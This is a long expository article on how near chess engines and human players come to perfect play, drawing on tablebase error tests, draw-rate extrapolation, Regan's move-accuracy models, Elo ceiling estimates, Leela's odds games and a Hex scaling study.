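Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network ranks the legal moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses both outputs to look ahead, usually adding one position to its analysis at each step.

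Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every three- and four-piece position in the endings they chose, leaving out positions in which all moves have the same value. They counted only blunders in the exact sense as mistakes. The results for the stronger of two networks were as follows:

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes with 400 search steps |
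|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

With search, the engine made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 29,000, and none in the three-piece endings. Search improved play about as much as a great deal of training did. In the queen against rook ending, a much weaker network using 400 search steps made 3,750 mistakes, slightly fewer than the strong network made without search.

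The remaining mistakes mostly came from positions where the result becomes clear only many moves later. In one of them, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network ranked the drawing move highest and rated the resulting position best, so the search kept returning to it and took about 12,000 steps to switch to a winning move. Search can also make the choice of move worse. In another position, the network alone chose the winning move, but the search preferred a drawing one until step 2,700. Haque and colleagues blame errors in the network's estimates of who is winning, because the search relies on those estimates until it looks deep enough to reach the actual result.

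Five pieces were harder. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, describe a test on a random 1% of the positions with a queen and rook against a queen. The error rates rose sharply:

| Search steps | Four-piece endings | Five-piece sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (network alone) | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

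With 400 steps, the engine erred about 25 times as often in the five-piece sample. This comparison exaggerates the effect of adding a piece, because the researchers picked a single five-piece ending that they knew was difficult. In both samples, errors fell quickly as the search grew, and even 1,600 steps is a small search, which the researchers chose because they had limited computing power.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared Leela with Stockfish in 2023, mostly using the networks alone. Stockfish did better on three-piece endings and most five-piece endings, while Leela did better on most four-piece endings. The researchers sampled 1% of the five-piece positions. Both engines did badly when a bishop and knight faced a pawn. In drawn positions of that kind, Stockfish's network chose a losing move 7.5% of the time and Leela's 3.6%.

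Some of Stockfish's mistakes came in situations where people rarely go wrong. When it had a queen and rook against a single pawn, it made 87% of its mistakes in winning positions while attacking the pawn.

These figures are weak evidence of how Stockfish plays at full strength. Its network is small and fast so that the engine can evaluate huge numbers of positions during a search, and testing the network alone removes that search, which is the engine's main strength. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, hundreds of points below the best engines. When they let the engines search 400 positions, in tests on four selected sets of four-piece endgames, both made far fewer mistakes, though Leela remained ahead.

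In their talk on the five-piece test, Haque and colleagues say that programs of this type are not close to perfect play. They add that the programs win as both White and Black when they play themselves, which could not happen if they played perfectly. They reached the same conclusion about Go, using an exact solver for certain endgames. Their conclusion seems too harsh for chess, because one error in 29,000 positions after a tiny search is close to perfect by most standards, at least with four pieces on the board.

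### From a few pieces to the full game

It is hard to say how far these results apply to the rest of chess. The tournament games in Anderson and colleagues' study supplied fewer than one graded move per game, while a typical game has dozens of moves by each player. The sample is also not random. Strong players resign hopeless endings and agree to draws in dull ones, so the endings they play out are probably harder than average. Their error rate in these positions could be higher or lower than in the opening or middlegame, and tablebases can't be used to find out which.

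The human and engine figures are not directly comparable because the engine tests weighted all legal positions equally, including many that no sensible game would produce, while the human studies used positions people had reached. A fair comparison would run the engines on the same positions the people faced, with a realistic amount of search.

Perfect endgame knowledge adds very little to an engine's playing strength. *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a computer chess forum thread, includes a test of Stockfish against a copy of itself that could look up six-piece tables. Over 50,000 fast games, the version without tables scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 rating points with a margin of error of 1.46. Either Stockfish's search already handles these endings almost perfectly, or the moves before them usually decide the result. Either way, any large headroom above today's engines must lie in positions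 with more pieces, where no tablebase can grade the moves.

People may have more to gain from better endgame play, because they throw away wins in positions that engines rarely misplay. But endgames account for only part of human headroom in chess, and researchers can compare earlier moves only with an engine's choices.

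## Draw rates in chess as a sign of the ceiling

No tablebase covers positions with most of the pieces still on the board, so people have looked for indirect signs of how close the best players are to perfect play. The most popular is the draw rate, the share of games that end in a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, believed that with proper play "the legitimate issue of a game ought to be a draw", according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Yet 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches.

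If chess is a draw with perfect play, as checkers is, neither side can win unless the other blunders. Players who blunder less should therefore draw more, and the draw rate should approach 100% as they approach perfection. If the opening position were a forced win for White, the draw rate between strong players would fall towards zero instead. *God's Chess Rating* (2021), a blog post signed rutmanip, plotted draw rates for humans and engines and found that they rise with rating, which suggests that chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it.

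### Current draw rates

Ordinary tournament players drew about 28% of their slow games from late 2021 to 2023, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026). Elite grandmasters draw more than 70% of their games, according to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026). *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) gives draw rates of 65% to 75% for the human elite and 95% for the top engines.

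Correspondence players, who have days to think about each move and may consult engines, draw about as often as the engines do. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the rate at around 98% in many tournaments. The world championship finals listed by CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, show how it climbed:

| Correspondence final | Years | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
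| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The draw rate dipped in the 32nd correspondence chess world championship final because one player lost 13 of 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner, a draw rate of about 97%. Jon Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error, as he recounts in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In the next final, the first 55 games reported were all draws, according to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Jouni, 2023). Nine wins then appeared at once, after the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov died with games unfinished.

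### Extrapolating to 100%

If draws rise with rating, it is tempting to ask at what rating they would reach 100%. elpapa, in *Perfect play*, a computer chess forum thread, proposed finding out as follows:

1. Collect games between players with nearly equal ratings, because a large gap in strength produces wins even when the stronger player is far from perfect.
2. Work out the draw rate at each rating level.
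3. Plot draw rate against rating and fit a line or curve.
4. Extend the line to 100% and read off the rating.

The result depends heavily on the data used in step 3. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated how often equally rated humans drew between 2015 and early 2020. Different pairs of points from their estimates give very different ceilings:

| Points used to draw the line | Rating at which the line reaches 100% |
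|---|---|
| 1700 (27% draws) and 2300 (40%) | about 5,070 |
| 2000 (30%) and 2300 (40%) | 4,100 |
| 2200 (35%) and 2300 (40%) | 3,500 |

The draw rate rises faster at higher ratings, so a line fitted to the strongest players alone is steeper and reaches 100% draws at a lower rating. All three lines also extend more than a thousand rating points beyond the data.

Published estimates vary just as widely. In *Perfect play*, the user megamau kept only games between engines within 20 rating points of each other and got a straight line for the draw rate, which reached 100% at a rating of about 4,400. A parabola fitted the data better, but another participant, Kai Laskos, suspected that many of the engines rated above 3,000 were related. Related engines tend to evaluate positions alike, so they draw with each other more often, which would bend the curve upward and make the ceiling look closer than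 it is.

*God's Chess Rating* extrapolated draw rates from human and engine games and estimated that they would reach 100% at a rating of 5,237. Its author called this only a lower bound, because the draw rate should rise more slowly as it nears 100%. In *is there a maximum theoretical elo*, a Lichess discussion, the author added that engines were still rated too low for this flattening to show. But a straight line from a 30% draw rate at 2000 to 100% at 5,237 predicts only 65% at 3600, roughly where the best engines now stand, while those engines already draw about 95% of their games. The draw rate therefore seems to rise more steeply than the line before it flattens.

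The lowest estimates of the ceiling come from engine players who saw draw rates rise. In a reader's comment on Friedel (2026), *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, jbuczyna recalls extrapolating draw rates around 2010, as engines grew stronger and had more thinking time, and getting 3,800. jbuczyna now thinks the figure should be closer to 3,700. In the forum thread *Chess is a Draw* (2024), the user towforce also estimated about 3,700, after expecting well over 4,000 from older charts.

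The gap between these estimates and today's engines depends on the rating list. Uri Blass noted in the same thread that, on two lists from the same group of testers, the top engine was rated above 3800 in fast games and below 3650 in slower ones. A ceiling of 3700 would be below the best engine on the first list and above it on the second. *God's Chess Rating* also put human and engine ratings on a single axis, although they come from different pools.

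### Draws after neural-network engines

Human draw rates can also change while ratings stay the same. Ben-Moshe and Genesove analysed 3.9 million slow tournament games played between March 2015 and November 2023. The draw rate was about 24% until the Covid pandemic interrupted tournaments in 2020 and about 28% after play resumed. The median rating fell slightly, from 1951 to 1928, which should have meant fewer draws. Among pairs of players who met with the same colours both before and after the interruption, the draw rate still rose by about four percentage points after controlling for ratings.

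One suggested explanation for the rise in draws is that better engines improved players' preparation. In September 2020, the free engine Stockfish added a neural network and gained roughly 130 rating points. The rise had not faded by late 2023, so it is unlikely that players were just rusty or cautious after a long break. Still, the data included only game results, not who used engines, so it remains possible that players had become more averse to risk.

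Ratings are relative, so they barely change when everyone improves together. In the new data, players rated 2000 drew and won about as often as players rated 2144 had before, and players rated 1700 did about as well as players rated 1906 had. If better play is the reason, human headroom in chess shrank after 2020 without showing up in ratings.

Changes in draw rates over time are a problem for extrapolation because they also change the rating assigned to perfect play, even though perfect play itself stays the same. In the later period, the estimated draw rate was 29.4% at a rating of 1700 and 44.8% at 2300. A line through those two points reaches 100% at about 4,450, some 600 points lower than the line through the same two ratings before 2020.

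### Saturated ratings

When most games are drawn, even a large difference in accuracy produces a small difference in rating. Suppose two players draw 95 games out of 100 and the better one wins the other five. The better player scores 52.5 points out of 100, an expected score of 0.525. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives

gap = 400 × log10(0.525 / 0.475) ≈ 17 points

If a fraction *D* of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others averages 1 − *D*/2 points per game. The largest possible Elo gap at that draw rate is therefore 400 × log10((2 − *D*)/*D*).

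| Draw rate | Highest possible score | Largest measurable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 301 points |
| 70% | 0.65 | 108 points |
| 95% | 0.525 | 17 points |
| 98% | 0.51 | 7 points |

If two players draw 95% of their games and one wins the rest, their ratings would be only 17 points apart, even if the winner plays perfectly and the loser makes a losing mistake in one game in twenty. Intermittent Conjecture's *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) gives a more extreme hypothetical match, with 12 wins, no losses and 123,765 draws. The gap would be about 0.03 points, even if one player were perfect and the other only nearly so.

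The cap applies only to opponents that draw that often. An engine could still gain hundreds of points by playing weaker opponents that draw less. But if the engines at the top of a rating list mostly draw with one another, they will have similar ratings whether or not they are close to the ceiling.

One remedy is WILO, which rates engines on wins and losses alone (lkaufman, 2021, *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*). If one engine wins three games for every one it loses, WILO puts it 191 points ahead at any draw rate. With 95% draws, the ordinary formula puts it about 9 points ahead. WILO needs many more games, since 2,000 games at that draw rate produce only about 100 with a winner. It also still measures only the gap between the two engines.

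### Ratings for correspondence chess

Under the old rating system of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), games between top players hardly affected their ratings because nearly all were drawn. In 2021 the federation commissioned a new system from Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician, and adopted it in 2023.

In Glickman's model, the chance of a draw depends on how strong the players are. ICCF (2025) sets out the calculation. Each rating is first rescaled by subtracting 1500 and dividing by 173.7. For players with rescaled ratings *a* and *b*, each outcome then gets a weight:

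- a win for the first player has weight e^*a*
- a draw has weight 3 × e^(1.17 × (*a* + *b*)/2)
- a loss has weight e^*b*

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. For two players rated 1500, both rescaled ratings are zero and the weights are 1, 3 and 1, so the chance of a draw is 3/5, or 60%. For two players rated 2500, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 8 to 1, so the chance is 80%. The federation notes that its top players draw more often than this. It chose 80% partly because some strong players draw less, and partly to make the opponent's rating matter more.

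Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2500 should score 0.76 against one rated 2300, so a draw lowers the stronger player's rating considerably. Glickman's new formula gives an expected score of only about 0.56, because it predicts a draw in three games out of four. An ordinary draw therefore no longer counts as a bad result for the stronger player, but the formula cannot recover information that the draws do not contain.

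Extrapolated draw rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through draw rates of 60% at a rating of 1500 and 80% at 2500 reaches 100% at 3500. The ICCF curve passes through the same two points but gives 91% at 3500 and 99% at about 5,770, and it never reaches 100%. If the true curve has a similar shape, there is no rating at which every game is drawn.

Other correspondence players want to grade draws. Nickel organised a 78-game tournament, starting in November 2025, to test a tiebreak system devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, and a draw scores 3–1 if one side has extra material or 2–2 otherwise. The system would separate some players who are now tied, but extra material is only a rough guide to who was closer to winning.

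### Draws between imperfect players

As the awari programs showed, players can draw often without playing accurately. This is even easier in chess, because a small advantage is usually not enough to win. In the thread *Perfect play*, H. G. Muller objected that even 100% draws would show only that the players' mistakes were too similar in size to push the game out of the "draw zone".

A high draw rate between players doesn't show that they play almost perfectly. A chess.com discussion, *the rating of a perfect player*, points out that players rated around 2700 often draw with each other, yet the best engines score close to 100% against them. The engines, with their 95% draw rate, could also be far from perfect, and this might not become clear until they faced a much stronger opponent.

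Old correspondence games give direct evidence of hidden errors. Edwards recently analysed old wins and draws with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. In one earlier game, engines of the time recommended castling in a position from a published opening book, which led to an ending where White was a pawn up but could not win. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending. Two players who followed those engines would have drawn, so the missed win would have raised the draw rate.

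The rules also produce draws. In Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, Edwards spent 37 moves getting Osipov to advance a pawn, as one step in a long plan. The next step would have exceeded the 50-move limit, so Edwards had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw.

Qi had Stockfish play itself from 100 common openings under two versions of the repetition rule. Normally a game is drawn when the same position occurs three times. In the modified version, White loses by completing the repetition, and Qi barred White's engine from choosing such moves. The draw rate fell, and both White and Black won more often, although the engine and search depth were the same under both rules. Many draws therefore depend on the repetition rule, and a lower draw rate doesn't necessarily mean less accurate play.

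Draw rates also depend on players' incentives. Among games in March 2026 between players rated at least 2700, Qi found a draw rate well below the usual elite level. Qi attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion and where a win is worth much more than a draw. In correspondence chess, where an opponent using an engine would exploit most risks, players may not try to win at all. Jouni quotes a game from the 33rd final in which the players repeated moves and agreed to a draw after 15 moves, which counts as much towards the draw rate as a draw with 100 accurate moves.

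### Unbalanced openings

Engine testers now avoid many of these draws by starting games from positions that favour one side. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading engine tournament, a panel chooses the openings and the engines play each one twice, swapping colours so that neither benefits overall. A mild imbalance does not prevent most draws. A participant in *Perfect play* reported that engines rated around 3500 still drew about 90% of the games in a TCEC final from unbalanced openings. Testers therefore look for openings so close to the border between a win and a draw that White wins about half the time.

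Lopsided openings make the difference between engines easier to measure. If White wins half the games and draws the rest when the engines are equal, a much stronger engine could win every game as White and draw every game as Black. It would score 0.75, a gap of 191 Elo points, compared with the 17 possible at a 95% draw rate. This gap is not comparable with one measured from the normal starting position, because good players would rarely allow such openings.

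Playing each opening twice, with the engines swapping colors, can also prove that an engine blundered, even though nobody knows the value of the opening. The value is the same in both games, so if White wins one and draws the other, at least one game must contain a blunder. If White gets the same result in both games, the engines score equally on the pair. An engine can therefore win the match only if White's results differ in some pair, and TCEC finals do produce winners. So the best engines still make mistakes that change the result, at least in sharp positions. The test misses mistakes that both engines make, such as when each fails to win the same winning opening, so it gives only a minimum number of blunders.

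## The rating of a perfect chess player

Pairs of games from unbalanced openings prove that the best engines still blunder, but they don't measure how many rating points the engines lose by blundering. Estimates of a perfect player's rating range from about 3,200, which is below the ratings of today's engines, to more than 40,000. The estimates differ partly because they extrapolate from different measurements and partly because they assume different things about how a perfect player would play.

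### Regan's accuracy measures

Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, rates chess players by their moves instead of their results, partly to detect players who secretly use engines. Moves provide far more data, since a top player may finish only 100 games in a year but make about 3,000 moves worth analysing. *When Data Serves Turkey* (Regan, 2016) rates Sergey Karjakin's play in the 12 regular games of the 2016 world championship match at 2890 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2835, give or take about 130 points each.

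The method starts with an engine, which gives every legal move a value in pawns. Regan then uses two measures of accuracy:

- The first-move match is the share of positions in which the player chose the engine's top move.
- The average scaled error is the average value that the player's moves lost compared with the engine's top move, after an adjustment for lopsided positions.

If the best move is worth +0.48 and the player chooses one worth −0.27, the raw error is 0.75 pawns. Regan adjusts these errors because they grow when one side is ahead. Grandmasters rated about 2600 lost 0.06 pawns per move in even positions and 0.12 when they were 0.75 pawns ahead. The adjustment shrinks errors in lopsided positions so that players of a given rating have roughly the same average error whatever the score.

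Neither measure accounts for how hard the positions were, so Regan also built a model that predicts a player's moves. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, gives each legal move a number between 0 and 1:

*u* = exp(−(*δ*/*s*)^*c*)

Here *δ* is the scaled error of the move, *s* is the player's sensitivity to small differences in value and *c* is their consistency in avoiding large mistakes. Regan's *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) then gives the probability of a move as *p*₁^(1/*u*), where *p*₁ is the probability of the best move. If a position has two legal moves and the worse one has a *u* of 0.5, its probability is the square of *p*₁. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, they are about 0.62 and 0.38. The average of *p*₁ over all positions is the predicted first-move match. As *s* approaches zero, so does the probability of any inferior move. A perfect player in this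 model therefore never chooses a move that the engine rates as worse.

### Why the intercepts disagree

To estimate the rating of a perfect player, Regan took 2.9 million positions from 48,416 games between players with nearly equal ratings, sorted them into 36 rating levels and plotted rating against average error. A straight line fitted to the points explained more than 99% of the variation. Regan extended the line to an error of zero and read off the rating there, called the intercept.

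The raw errors gave an intercept of at most 3,200 and the scaled errors one near 3,400. Both fits were excellent, so the quality of the fit could not show which figure was right. Regan pointed out that he could have stopped after the first and reported that a very large dataset put perfection at 3,200. Newer data, in University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), widened the range further:

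| Measure | Data | Rating at "perfection" |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled error, straight line | Slow games, July to December 2024 | 3,193 |
| Raw error, straight line | 2016 dataset | at most 3,200 |
| Scaled error, straight line | 2016 dataset | about 3,400 |
| Scaled error, quadratic curve | Slow games, January 2025 | about 3,500 |
| Scaled error | Online blitz, on Chess.com's rating scale | above 4,600 |
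| First-move match of 100% | 2025 analysis | above 5,000 |

Regan estimates that fast play lowers quality by more than 600 points and that Chess.com's ratings run at least 200 points above FIDE's. Adjusting for both lowers the blitz figure from 4,600 to about 3,800.

The first-move match gives such high figures because its target of 100% is too high. Many positions have several equally good moves, so even two perfect players would often choose differently. Major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths Regan uses, and reading the line at 75% gives a rating between 3,500 and 4,000.

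A stronger player can match an engine's first choice less often than a weaker one. In the discussion of his *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan reports using the engine Komodo to grade ten games that AlphaZero won against Stockfish. Komodo's first choice matched 59.5% of AlphaZero's moves and 68.5% of Stockfish's, but AlphaZero's average error was smaller, at 0.019 pawns against 0.027. Regan acknowledges that ten games picked because AlphaZero won them are a poor sample, but they show that match rate and average error can rank players differently.

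Scaled error has the opposite problem, because a player who sees further than the engine grading the moves will appear to err whenever they disagree. That engine runs quickly, at a strength of about 3,100 to 3,200. A reader called clumma objected to the 2016 analysis on these grounds, arguing that the intercept was just the engine's rating. Regan agreed that it estimates perfect play only as that engine judges it. But stronger engines and deeper searches have generally lowered the intercept. They would have raised it if clumma were right, so the intercept is not a reliable measure of the engine's strength either.

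Zero error is also a stricter standard than perfect play, because the engine records errors that don't change the result. Regan advises treating any figure above 3,100 from these data as needing other evidence.

### Strategies that score 25% against anyone

Regan's other argument needs no extrapolation. He calls a strategy top-class if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every possible opponent, including one designed specifically to beat it. Suppose a top-class player has a rating of *R* and an opponent has a rating of *R* + *d*. The Elo formula then requires

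1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) ≥ 0.25

so 10^(*d*/400) can be at most 3, and *d* can be at most 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. If any existing engine is top-class, nobody can have a rating more than 191 points above it, however well they play. Regan rounds the figure to 200 and concludes that if Stockfish 17 is top-class, the ceiling lies no higher than the 3800s.

The base rating depends on the rating list and the speed of play. Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, at 3,553 in its fastest games, 3,627 in slower ones and 3,665 in the slowest. Adding 191 points gives caps of 3,744, 3,818 and 3,856.

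The strategy has to include some randomness. If an engine always played the same move in the same position, an opponent who found one winning game could keep repeating it and score 100%. Regan imagines an engine that chooses at random between moves it evaluates as equal or nearly equal, which makes it hard for an opponent to steer towards a known mistake.

Nobody has proved that any engine is top-class, meaning that it would score at least 0.25 against every possible opponent. Even if Stockfish never won a game, an opponent would have to beat it more than half the time to push its score below 0.25. That seems a lot, given that the top engines draw about 95% of their games from normal openings, but those games are against similar engines.

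An earlier version of the argument shows how risky such claims can be. In 2017, Regan proposed that a slightly randomised Stockfish 8 could score 10% to 15% against any strategy. Those scores correspond to a rating gap of 301 to 382 points. Stockfish was then rated 3,226 in the TCEC championship ratings, so Regan put the ceiling at 3,500 to 3,600. Stockfish 9 appeared a few weeks later, and the Computer Chess Index now rates it 470 points below Stockfish 18 in the fastest games and 268 points below in the slowest. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish 9 should score about 6% against Stockfish 18 in the fastest games and 18% in the slowest. The 2017 claim has therefore probably failed for fast chess. It has held so far for slow chess, but only against opponents that were not designed specifically to beat Stockfish 8.

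Another reader, Peter Gerdes, argued that about 3,600 might be a good limit for programs that people could build, but not for a player with unlimited computing power. Such a player could simulate every possible opponent and choose the lines in which they were most likely to make mistakes. Regan replied that his own claim already covers that player and that a program scoring over 90% would refute it.

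The cap also assumes that a single rating predicts a player's results against every opponent. Real ratings combine results against many opponents, so a player who beat weaker engines more often than Stockfish does might be rated more than 191 points above it on some lists.

### Bounds from random and sensible play

A rough calculation from 2025 estimated the ceiling from the bottom of the rating scale, based on how often a very weak player would draw against a perfect one by luck.

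Shannon's averages for chess are about 35 legal moves in a position and 40 moves by each player in a game. In the worst case for a player who moves at random, only one of the 35 moves ever keeps the draw, and the chance of finding it 40 times in a row is (1/35)^40. A draw is worth half a point, so the random player's expected score is at least 0.5 × (1/35)^40, which the calculation rounds to 5 × 10^−62. If chess is a forced win for one side, the random player has the same average score because it can win when it has that side. The Elo formula turns this score into a gap of 24,520 points. Random play had earned a rating of 477 in a tournament of weak and joke programs, so the calculation puts perfect play at no more than 24,997.

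A second version replaces the random player with one that avoids absurd moves, such as giving away a queen, and picks at random among three sensible ones. The expected score is now at least 0.5 × (1/3)^40, or about 5 × 10^−20 after rounding, and the gap is 7,720 points. This player's rating is unknown but almost certainly lower than Carlsen's peak of 2882, so adding the gap to Carlsen's rating gives an upper bound of 10,602 for a perfect player.

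A third estimate extrapolates from search depth, the number of single moves that an engine looks ahead, and is not a bound. In 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20, the engine Houdini 1.5a gained about 66.3 rating points for each extra single move, and its rating at depth 20 was about 2,894. A 40-move game contains 80 single moves. If the gain stays constant up to depth 80, where the engine can see the whole game, perfect play has a rating of 2,894 + 60 × 66.3, or 6,872.

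All three figures depend on the length of the game. Human games last about 38 moves on average, but games between computers on one playing site averaged 64, because computers seldom make the mistakes that end a game early. Repeating the calculations for 64 moves raises every estimate:

| Method | 40-move games | 64-move games |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from random play | 24,997 | 40,126 |
| Upper bound from sensible play | 10,602 | 15,217 |
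| Extrapolation from search depth | 6,872 | 10,054 |

Rounding makes the first two figures for 40 moves slightly low; without it, they are about 25,300 and 10,640. Each additional move adds 618 points to the first bound and 191 to the second. A perfect player could prolong the game to give a weak opponent more chances to err, so a bound based on average game length is not a strict upper limit.

The looseness comes mainly from the assumption that only one move is ever good enough. In drawn positions, many moves usually keep the draw, so random play would survive far more often and the true gap would be much smaller. The starting ratings matter less. Critics doubted that random play deserves 477, because about a third of the programs in that tournament were worse than random, and one critic guessed −300. Using −300 would lower the first bound by less than 800 points out of 25,000.

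Depth extrapolation has a different weakness, because each extra level of depth adds less than the one before. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, reports matches between copies of the engine that differed by one level of depth. Depth 8 beat depth 7 by 191 points, depth 13 beat depth 12 by 91, and depth 18 beat depth 17 by 52.

The implied ceiling depends on how the decline continues. Between depths 13 and 18, the gain fell by about 11% per level. If it kept falling at that rate, all the remaining levels would add about 430 points. If the gain were instead inversely proportional to the square of the depth, which fits the measurements from depth 10 onward about as well, the levels from 19 to 80 would add about 700. Houdini's constant gain of 66.3 points per level would add 4,100 over the same range.

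Even at depth 80, an engine would not play perfectly. Engines reach great depths by skipping most lines, and newer engines skip more of them. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. An engine's estimated rating at a nominal depth of 80 is therefore not an estimate of a perfect player's rating.

### Perfect play and best responses

Every estimate so far has treated the perfect player as a single player with a single rating. But many different players satisfy the definition of perfect play, and they would get different results. Assuming that chess is a draw, consider three players with access to a complete tablebase of the game, and a fourth who also knows the opponent's program:

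- The first picks at random among the moves that keep the draw. In the opening it would be about as likely to push a pawn at the edge of the board as to take the centre.
- The second lets Stockfish choose among the moves that keep the draw.
- The third plays the best strategy for a modified game in which the opponent's moves are occasionally random, so it prefers positions where a slip would be costly.
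- The fourth plays a best response to one particular opponent, and will make a losing move if it knows that this opponent will not find the refutation.

None of the first three can lose from the starting position, but the first would drift into passive positions where a strong engine can easily draw. Against engines it might draw nearly every game and end up rated near the average of its opponents, below the best of them. It would still beat weak players, because they would eventually blunder into a lost position and it would never give up the win. Its rating would depend heavily on who it played.

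The second player would keep up the pressure and should do better against everyone. The fourth could do far better against its chosen opponent. If that opponent always plays the same moves in the same positions, and makes a losing mistake in at least one line the fourth player can reach, the fourth player can win every game. The same risky moves would lose against a perfect player.

The fourth player scores more than the second against Stockfish but loses to the second in direct games, and no pair of Elo ratings can predict both results. "The rating of perfect play" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which perfect player and which opponents. A top-class strategy avoids this problem by setting one limit that holds for all of these players, which is why Regan prefers it to any definition of perfection.

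### Games at piece odds

Real programs already come close to playing best responses to humans. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero to give odds, which means starting the game without one of its pieces. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the training games pit a Leela network that starts a piece down against a network that imitates human play. The two networks never swap sides, so the program learns both how to play from behind and which replies to expect from a person.

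These programs are better than Stockfish at beating people, even though they are weaker at chess. According to players who have tried both, Stockfish beats the queen-odds version of Leela from the normal starting position, but strong players who easily beat Stockfish when it starts without its queen often lose to Leela when it does the same.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on computers at home, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat one of them over 30 consecutive games. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, with three minutes per player or the equivalent. Kaufman then added a second per move. In more than 400 further games against international masters and grandmasters, the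 only winner was Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, who scored 20–14. The next best player, the international master Felix Xie, lost 25–32. Kaufman estimated that Leela performed at a FIDE blitz rating of about 2,580 with the added second, and more than 100 points higher without it.

Longer thinking time helps people a great deal. On November 29, 2025, players in Jerusalem met Leela with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Most games were at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the rook-odds results with blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50:

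| Handicap | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Human points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen for knight | Mostly international masters | About 3 minutes | More than 86% of the points | Under 0.14 |
| Rook | World top 50 | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 0.25 |
| Rook | Average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 0.29 |

Kaufman puts the difference in the quality of human play between the two speeds at about 600 points. He estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. Leela played only two knight-odds games in this event and won both, so the event provides little evidence for the knight estimate.

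Odds games also offer a rare chance to measure human headroom directly, because the best possible score is hardly in doubt. Few players would question that an extra rook wins from the starting position, though nobody has proved it. A perfect player would therefore score 1 point per game against Leela. The Jerusalem players averaged 0.29, so their headroom was about 0.7 points per game, and grandmasters from the world's top 50 had about as much at blitz speed. Every game that Leela won or drew contains at least one human blunder in the exact sense, a move that gave up a theoretical win.

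The blunders were often subtle. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Kaufman says Leela kept the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. In the queen-for-knight games, the people who won needed more than 70 moves on average.

These results measure how people play in positions that a program chose because people handle them badly. They don't give a rating for perfect play, since Leela would lose every odds game to a perfect opponent. They show that an opponent who aims at human weaknesses can get much more from the same position than an engine that looks for the objectively best move. Handicap stones in Go play a similar role to odds in chess.

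### Hex, where the ceiling is known

Extrapolating strength from computing power is common in chess, and small games offer a way to check the method. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested it on Hex, where players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex has no draws, so rising draw rates cannot narrow the rating gaps between players.

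Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies during training, which gave 2,800 players of varying strength. The players played one another in about 700 million games. Jones also matched the best of them against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set the rating of perfect play at zero.

On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training stayed at the level of random play until training reached some minimum. It then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two games in three. It levelled off at zero once the players reached perfect play.

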